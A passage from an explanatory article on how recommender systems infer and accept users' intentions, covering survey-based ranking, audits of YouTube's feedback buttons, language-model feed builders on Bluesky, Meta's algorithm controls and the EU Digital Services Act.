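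Surveys also take people's time and attention. Kuaishou keeps its surveys rare because they interrupt viewing, and a person who came to relax may not want to answer a question every few videos. Predicting people's answers reduces this burden, but the system then relies more on guesswork.

### Inferring what people have chosen not to say

A system that identifies intentions accurately may discover things people would rather keep private. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, by Stray, Halevy and colleagues, gives an example in which privacy is a reason for a platform not to infer whether someone has a particular disease, but early information might help that person.

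The same conflict can arise with ordinary purposes. A shop that infers a pregnancy could recommend useful products, but could also reveal the pregnancy to a relative who shares the account. Someone looking for a new job may want help from a video service but not want the job search to affect what appears on a screen at work.

People can refuse to answer a survey, but a company that trains a model on other people's answers can predict what those who refused would have said. Whether this is troubling depends on the question. Guessing whether someone enjoyed a cooking video is much less sensitive than guessing why they watched a video on divorce.

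Companies can reduce the risk by leaving sensitive purposes out of the model and deleting an inferred intention when the visit ends. For example, recommending background music to someone who wants it now doesn't require a permanent record of that intention. These limits would make some recommendations less useful, which is a reason to let people decide whether to accept the trade-off.

### Questions chosen because they predict retention

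Bakhshi and colleagues compared their question about returning with two others, about whether a video matched the person's interests and whether it was worth their time. They checked how much each answer improved a prediction of whether the person would come back the next day.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% |
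| With "matches your interests" | 78.2% |
| With "likely to return" | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a significant difference, and the researchers chose it for ranking. This makes commercial sense, but it brings back the weaknesses of retention as a measure. Respondents predict what they will do, which may not be what they want to do. Someone who has tried for months to spend less time on an app might honestly answer "very likely". The "worth your time" question comes closer to measuring satisfaction, but it would not be chosen if the questions were judged by next-day visits.

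Companies can also choose survey questions because the answers agree with other measures. Participants told Cunningham and colleagues that platforms had tried different wordings to find answers that matched their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a company can search for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its measures of misinformation. Demoting posts rated bad for the world may have been right, but if their account is right, the survey served partly to support a decision the company already favoured.

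It is reasonable to check survey questions against other evidence, because answers unrelated to anything people did later might be random taps. A question that predicts retention on average can still add information about individual posts. When Meta's researchers used their survey question in ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by only 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.026, while use of the "not interested" button fell by 2.6 points and reports of bad content fell by 1.36. The main effect seems to have been that people saw fewer unwanted videos.

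Meta also uses the interest question for Reels, although that question did not significantly improve predictions of next-day return. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question in ranking political posts, which reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence in 2024 that using item-level surveys in ranking improves retention. Meta and Kuaishou have since reported small gains. These results give companies a commercial reason to use more of what their users tell them. They don't show what a company would do if users said they were more satisfied with a feed that they visited less often.

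## Letting users state and correct their intentions

A model trained on survey answers still only predicts what most people would say. Users can tell the company directly by pressing "Not interested", but this helps only if their recommendations then change, which outsiders can test.

### Do the buttons work?

In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation published *Does This Button Work?*, a test of YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers. The volunteers used a browser extension that added a "Stop recommending" button to videos. Mozilla randomly divided them into groups, and the group determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four signals or nothing. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube recommended videos similar to those each group had rejected.

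| Signal sent to YouTube | Fall in similar recommendations, compared with no signal |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube replied that its controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. The disagreement was therefore partly about what the controls are for. A viewer who rejects one video about a war may expect to see fewer war videos, but YouTube had never promised that.

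A later audit found "Not interested" much more effective. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, created automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly used a single method to try to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage but had little effect on the recommendations shown beside a video.

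The two tests are hard to compare. The automated accounts had a short history with one obvious interest, and they pressed the button repeatedly. Mozilla's volunteers had their own histories, which gave YouTube many other reasons to recommend similar videos. The button can work for someone persistent, at least on the homepage, but it probably works less well for an ordinary viewer who presses it once or twice.

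Users disagree about whether such buttons work. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, interviewed 15 users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Two complained that Twitter or Bluesky kept showing them content they had asked to see less of. Another had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw politics, but found that "not interested" worked well on Twitter.

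A company can also act on a button press without the user noticing much difference. When Facebook introduced "Show more" and "Show less" in 2022, it said they would change the ranking score of a post and similar posts only temporarily, according to Thurrott's *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*. The buttons are now called "Interested" and "Not interested", according to an update to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), but neither pair of names indicates a time limit.

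The company also has to work out what the user objected to. In an example from Meta (2022), someone who clicks "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible may want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer posts about cars. Facebook's system uses patterns in the person's tastes and in the content of posts to estimate which, so even this explicit control relies on inference.

### From a button to a choice of algorithm

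Other controls let people say more, but each leaves some decisions to the company.

| Control | What the person can state | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" button | This post is unwanted | What was wrong with it, and how long to remember |
| Topic setting | More or less of a listed subject | Which posts belong to the subject |
| Reset | Disregard my past behaviour | How to build the new profile |
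| Sliders | How much each ingredient should count | Which ingredients to offer and how to measure them |
| Written instruction | Almost anything | How to interpret the words, and whether to act on them |
| Choice of ranking algorithm | Whose ranking to use | Which algorithms to allow |

A control that lets people say more doesn't always give them more influence. A keyword filter that removes every matching post may help someone more than a carefully written request that the company weighs against a thousand clicks.

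TikTok offers keyword filters and topic settings. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that the topic settings change how often a subject appears but do not eliminate it. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, which he describes as a fresh start that does not require unfollowing anyone. But the app then personalises recommendations again based on what the person does next, so someone who clicks on the same things after a reset may get much the same feed back.

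The approach in the last row of the table would spare people much of this work. A writer for The Markup describes retraining her son's YouTube recommendations by rejecting channels one at a time, and says she would rather pick from a menu that included "hate-free" recommendations or a list compiled by a chess channel she trusts. Bluesky comes close to this by letting users choose from tens of thousands of feeds made by other people, some of which have tens of thousands of users. Users still have to trust whoever made a feed, but they can leave it without leaving the network.

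### How a language model builds a feed from a written wish

Before language models, making a custom feed on Bluesky usually meant writing rules about keywords and accounts. El Malki and colleagues built Bonsai, which starts from an ordinary description, such as "local cycling news, but no races". It then works in four stages:

1. **Planning.** A language model reads the description and suggests where to look, such as accounts, hashtags, searches and existing feeds. It also drafts statements of what to include and what to limit. The person can edit all of these.
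2. **Sourcing.** The program collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back 96 hours, and then looks for new ones every half hour.
3. **Curating.** A language model compares each post with the statements and gives it a score from 0 to 10. Posts the person strongly prefers get 8 to 10, and posts they want less often get 1 or 2. A post they never want to see gets 0, and the program removes it.
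4. **Ranking.** The program orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity. The person chooses the balance from four presets, which include "Focused" and "Trending".

The last stage uses a weighted Borda count, a voting method in which each post earns points for its place on several lists. Suppose three posts remain after the program removes the race reports. First place on a list earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. In this invented example, "Focused" weights relevance at 0.6 and recency and popularity at 0.2 each. "Trending" weights relevance at 0.1, recency at 0.2 and popularity at 0.7.

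| Post | Relevance | Recency | Popularity | "Focused" score | "Trending" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for a new cycle lane | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 1.4 (first) | 0.4 (third) |
| Road closure this weekend | 2nd | 1st | 2nd | 1.2 (second) | 1.2 (second) |
| Joke about cyclists | 3rd | 3rd | 1st | 0.4 (third) | 1.4 (first) |

Popularity here means the number of likes, plus three times the number of reposts and twice the number of replies. Engagement can therefore still determine the order, but only if the person asks for it.

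Seven people each judged 60 posts to check whether Bonsai had followed the feed owners' instructions. They rated 70% relevant or perfectly relevant and 16% not relevant. Another 7% were posts the owners had asked not to see, and at that rate a feed of 50 would contain three or four of them.

Running a large language model on every post is also slow and expensive. El Malki and colleagues expect that a big platform would have to use language models mainly to interpret people's goals and leave most of the ranking to cheaper models.

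### What people found hard to write down

The 15 participants used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. Many were pleased with posts they wouldn't otherwise have found. One participant enjoyed liking and replying to posts without worrying that this would change the feed. People who train a recommender through their behaviour, as in Shirali's model, have to consider how their actions will change what it shows them.

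Others struggled to describe what they wanted. One tried to ask for posts that matched their sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". Another compared the problem to the judge who could not define pornography but knew it when he saw it. A third wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through the conflict. People can feel uncomfortable stating a preference that they would otherwise have shown only through their clicks.

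Some participants were content to let a platform learn from their behaviour. One trusted it to infer their interests from their likes. The person who was happy with Twitter's "not interested" button had learned to control that feed by clicking carefully. They also liked their Bonsai feed but didn't want to keep editing it. They wanted more control while continuing "to be lazy".

Of the 15 people who built feeds with Bonsai, four worked hard on theirs and thought it worthwhile. Five were satisfied with the first version and changed little. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either stopped using it or built a different one. One of these six had asked for people in their area. Bonsai had no data on where accounts were located but searched for suitable results anyway. It would have been more useful to tell the user that it couldn't carry out the request.

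All but one of the participants were academics, all already used Bluesky, and several disliked its standard recommendations. A custom feed may be less useful to someone who is happy with TikTok.

### Rules that people can inspect

Bonsai's language model scores every post, so a user may not know why a post received a 6. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) describes another system for Bluesky, in which the language model only labels posts by topic and suggests rules. If the user accepts a rule, an ordinary program applies it the same way every time, and the rule stays on a list that the user can edit.

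Goyal and colleagues first watched seven people use a version with filters and adjustable weights. The participants used filters for things they were sure about and weights for things they wanted a little more or less of. Keywords were often too literal. One person who wanted less political content could not find keywords that would catch it, and demoted individual authors instead.

The researchers then had ten people try three versions of an expanded system in a session of about 75 minutes.

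| Version | Controls | Trusted it to interpret them | Said controls interfered with reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons | Four levels of preference for each post | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Rules | Buttons, keyword and author filters, written requests, and an editable list of preferences | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Full set | All of these, plus matching by meaning, weights, explanations and a history of changes | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

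With only the buttons, seven people saw the system infer the wrong reason for their reaction to a post. One person chose "rarely show" for posts written in a language they couldn't read, and the system recorded a dislike of art and design. The full set of controls let people click on the part of a post they meant, so someone who saw a post about Elon Musk and podcasts could ask for more of one and less of the other.

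Four participants found one of the simpler versions more demanding than a version with more controls, mainly because it was harder to correct when it got their intentions wrong. The version with rules showed what it had recorded but not how each rule had affected the feed, which may be why people trusted it least.

None of the versions let people describe the feed as a whole. Six participants wanted more variety, balance or surprise, and one hoped that about 10% of the feed would ignore their instructions. A rule about one kind of post can't express these wishes. Wanting to discover things is also an intention, and a system that obeys every instruction about topics could keep people from doing so.

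The counts in the table come from ten people and one session, so they are only suggestive. Everyone also tried the buttons first, so their opinions of the other versions may partly reflect what they had already learned.

### An interview instead of an empty box

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (Popowski, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could find out what people want from a feed by asking them a few questions first, as a librarian usually does when someone asks for "something on Rome". The 400 Americans recruited for the study each began by describing in their own words a feed they would like.

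The researchers then randomly divided the participants into two groups. One group answered questions from a language model about what the feed was for, which subjects belonged in it, and what tone or style the posts should have. The other group got written advice to think about the same things and described the feed again on their own. Each person then rated the top 20 posts from their original feed and the top 20 from their new one, all chosen from up to 20,000 real Bluesky posts.

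| Second attempt | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

After the interview, people liked 56% of the posts in the new feed, compared with 50% in the original, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. Written advice made no significant difference for the group that received it, which suggests that people did not prefer the interview feeds only because they had thought about the subject for longer.

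The questions often revealed details that people had taken for granted. One participant had asked for news about "my community" without saying where that was, and after the interviewer asked, the new feed covered north-east Ohio. Another had asked for sports news and received mostly soccer, when they wanted four American leagues. People given only written advice found it harder to know what to say, and one was afraid of "getting it wrong somehow".

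More detail could also make a feed worse. Some people who preferred their original feed called the new one repetitive or too narrow. A *Star Wars* fan got fewer *Star Wars* posts after the interview, apparently because the additional preferences diluted the main one. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could encourage people to ask for kinds of posts that were scarce.

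The interview also made people more critical. Those who had been interviewed rated even their original feeds lower than the other group rated theirs. They may have become better judges of what they wanted, or simply started to notice faults.

Participants received $11 for the whole task, which took about 40 minutes, and judged the feeds in one sitting. It is unclear how many people would answer a series of questions unpaid. The three studies show that some ways of stating a wish work better than others. Because none of them randomly assigned anyone to an ordinary engagement-ranked feed, they don't show that people would prefer the resulting feeds to the ones large platforms already give them.

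### MySky's three-stage panel

A larger trial of user control is under way on Bluesky, where the MySky feed had more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026. The team that built it includes Renée DiResta of Georgetown University and Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows MySky's control panel, which lays out the stages of an ordinary recommender from top to bottom.

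| Stage | Settings shown |
|---|---|
| Sources | Posts from the past 7 days: 30% from accounts the person follows, 20% liked by those accounts, 25% from authors and topics the person has liked, 25% popular posts |
| Ranking | "Engaging" 0.50, "Constructive" 0.50, "Politics" 1.0 |
| Diversification | Penalties for repeated authors and repeated topics |

The panel labels only the politics setting as a default, so the other values may be one user's choices. The source percentages have to add up to 100, so someone who wants more posts from friends has to accept fewer from other sources.

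The ranking sliders work much like the weights in X's formula, except that the user sets them. Users can't change what "constructive" means, because MySky's builders had to define it, and they acknowledge that no algorithm is free of values. Their user count shows that many people are willing to read such a feed, but it doesn't measure how many of them have ever opened the panel.

### What Meta's controls accept

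Meta has brought some of these ideas to much larger services. It launched Your Algorithm for Instagram's short videos in December 2025 and extended it to the main feed and Explore page in June 2026, according to *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (Сизов, 2026). Facebook followed in October.

The control shows people a list of interests that Meta's system has inferred from their behaviour, and they can remove some or add others. Facebook users can also write what they want in their own words. *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that after users press "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask what they liked or disliked about the post. Someone who rejects a cousin's post about cars can then explain that they are tired of the topic but still want to see the cousin's posts.

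When Instagram's version reached the main feed in June, it did not let people ask for more posts from accounts they already follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). This is a large omission, because someone who mainly wants to see friends' photographs could adjust every topic on the list without getting more of them. Facebook also takes written requests only "within reason" (Bell, 2026, *Don't like your Facebook feed?*).

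Meta combines the requests it accepts with its existing signals, though Trattner reports that recommendations can change within the same session. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that a newly added interest gets extra weight only for a limited period. A temporary adjustment makes sense for a new interest, since the person's clicks will soon show whether they enjoy the posts, but it is less suitable for a subject they want to stop seeing.

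### When a click contradicts an instruction

Trattner, who researches news recommenders, gives the example of someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are good and both move on, but the person's feed may keep recommending articles about the illness. The person might tell the service to stop, then click on a headline about the same illness a few days later.

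When a person has told a service to stop recommending articles about an illness and then clicks on one, the click counts against the instruction if the service treats both as signals of the same kind. Suppose the service keeps a score for each subject, adds 1 for every article the person reads, and recommends the subject when the score is above 5. Two weeks of reading have brought the score to 20. The instruction subtracts 20, so the recommendations stop, but six more clicks will bring them back. The person might have clicked because a celebrity had the illness, or to check whether a frightening claim was true. They never withdrew the instruction, and they can't see how few clicks would override it.

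Trattner would instead treat an explicit pause or removal as a rule with a scope and a duration. The rule might cover unrequested recommendations about the illness but not articles from a newspaper the person follows, and it might last a month or until further notice.

| What happens next | Instruction as one signal | Instruction as a three-month rule |
|---|---|---|
| The person clicks on one headline | The subject moves closer to returning | No change |
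| A followed newspaper covers the illness | The story may move down the feed | The story appears as usual |
| A relative falls ill and the person searches for information | Recommendations may return without being requested | Search works normally, and recommendations stay paused until the person lifts the rule |
| Three months pass | The person can't tell whether the instruction still counts | The rule ends, or the service asks whether to renew it |

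The best argument for using signals is that people change their minds and forget what they once asked for. A rule set in January could hide something the person wants in June. Goyal and colleagues call the build-up of outdated or conflicting rules "preference debt". One of their participants expected to spoil the feed with hasty reactions and then have to fix it every couple of days. Giving each rule an end date, showing users a list of their rules, and occasionally asking whether an old rule still applies would reduce this problem.

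Rules can also remove the wrong posts. A request to exclude astrology might remove some astronomy, and the person may never find out. They will notice if a request for more astronomy brings in a few posts about astrology, and can correct it. Pilot therefore requires a closer match to exclude a post than to promote one.

These are reasons to design rules carefully, but they don't justify letting one click cancel an explicit request. The click shows that something caught the person's attention, which the instruction may have been meant to prevent. If the clicks continue, the service could ask whether the person wants to lift the pause. Trattner accepts that a milder request to "show less" can remain adaptive, as long as the service explains what "show less" means.

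A rule would also be easier to audit than a signal of unknown strength, because it is easier to decide what would count as failure. Researchers could exclude a topic, imitate ordinary browsing and record whether the topic came back before the agreed date. Trattner recommends tests of this kind, along with checks on whether "show less" makes a subject appear less often compared with a suitable baseline.

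### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors that determine their recommendations and any ways users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to choose and change their preferred one directly, so hiding the choice deep in a settings menu would not comply.

Article 38 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that is not based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. For example, Meta's *Facebook Search AI system* explains that people who search from the Feeds tab get unpersonalised results based on the words they type.

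Neither article requires a platform to follow a user's instructions. A feed without profiling does little for someone who wants personal recommendations about gardening but not dieting, because it removes the gardening recommendations too. Trattner notes that neither article creates a general right to a full reset.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend that platforms let young people reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that feedback have quick, direct and lasting effects. Facebook's original "Show less" button would fit poorly with this advice because its effect was temporary. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether a platform has met its legal duty to protect minors.

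The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which is expected to deal with unfair personalisation. Trattner wants new rules to guarantee that a pause lasts as long as the platform says it will, that people can suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and that platforms explain what will replace the paused content. This explanation matters because a service that replaces disaster videos with celebrity scandals has followed the instruction, but the person may be no happier with the feed.

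### The objection that hardly anyone uses controls

If only 5% of users give instructions, even a perfect control leaves the other 95% of feeds unchanged. There are good reasons to expect low use. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of 300 American YouTube users did not know that the "Not interested" button existed. Half of the ten participants in Goyal and colleagues' second study said that curating a feed conflicted with their reasons for opening one, and one said they would close the tab and go to Reddit if it felt like work. Only four of the ten wrote a request, even with the full set of controls in front of them.

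Whether people use a control also depends on how a service offers it. When Allcott and colleagues guided people through setting daily time limits, 89% used them. By contrast, witnesses in the states' case against Meta said that few teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" reminders. The groups and tools differed, but the gap suggests that low use of a hidden setting is weak evidence that people don't want what it does. Shoppers can give Amazon's shopping assistant instructions while they shop, so they don't have to look for a settings page, though the company reports the assistant's benefits mainly as sales.

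A short question in the feed may therefore reach more people than an elaborate panel. Facebook's follow-up questions partly take this approach. Goyal and colleagues suggest offering the next useful control when someone needs it instead of showing them all at once. A service could, for instance, ask what was wrong with a post after someone rejects it, and show the full list of rules only when several of them conflict.

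The people who do use controls could also help improve the default for others. If many of them exclude the same kind of video soon after joining, the company has a reason to test showing less of it to everyone. But these users may be unusual, as survey respondents can be. Earlier research that Goyal and colleagues cite also found that people given the same controls often choose very different settings, so no single default could suit them all.

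Controls may make it easier for a company to keep a bad default. El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a platform points to features that few people use while its main feed continues to maximise engagement. This would be harder to hide if platforms published how many people use each control and how much their recommendations change afterwards. Trattner wants much stronger controls but says they can't replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings.
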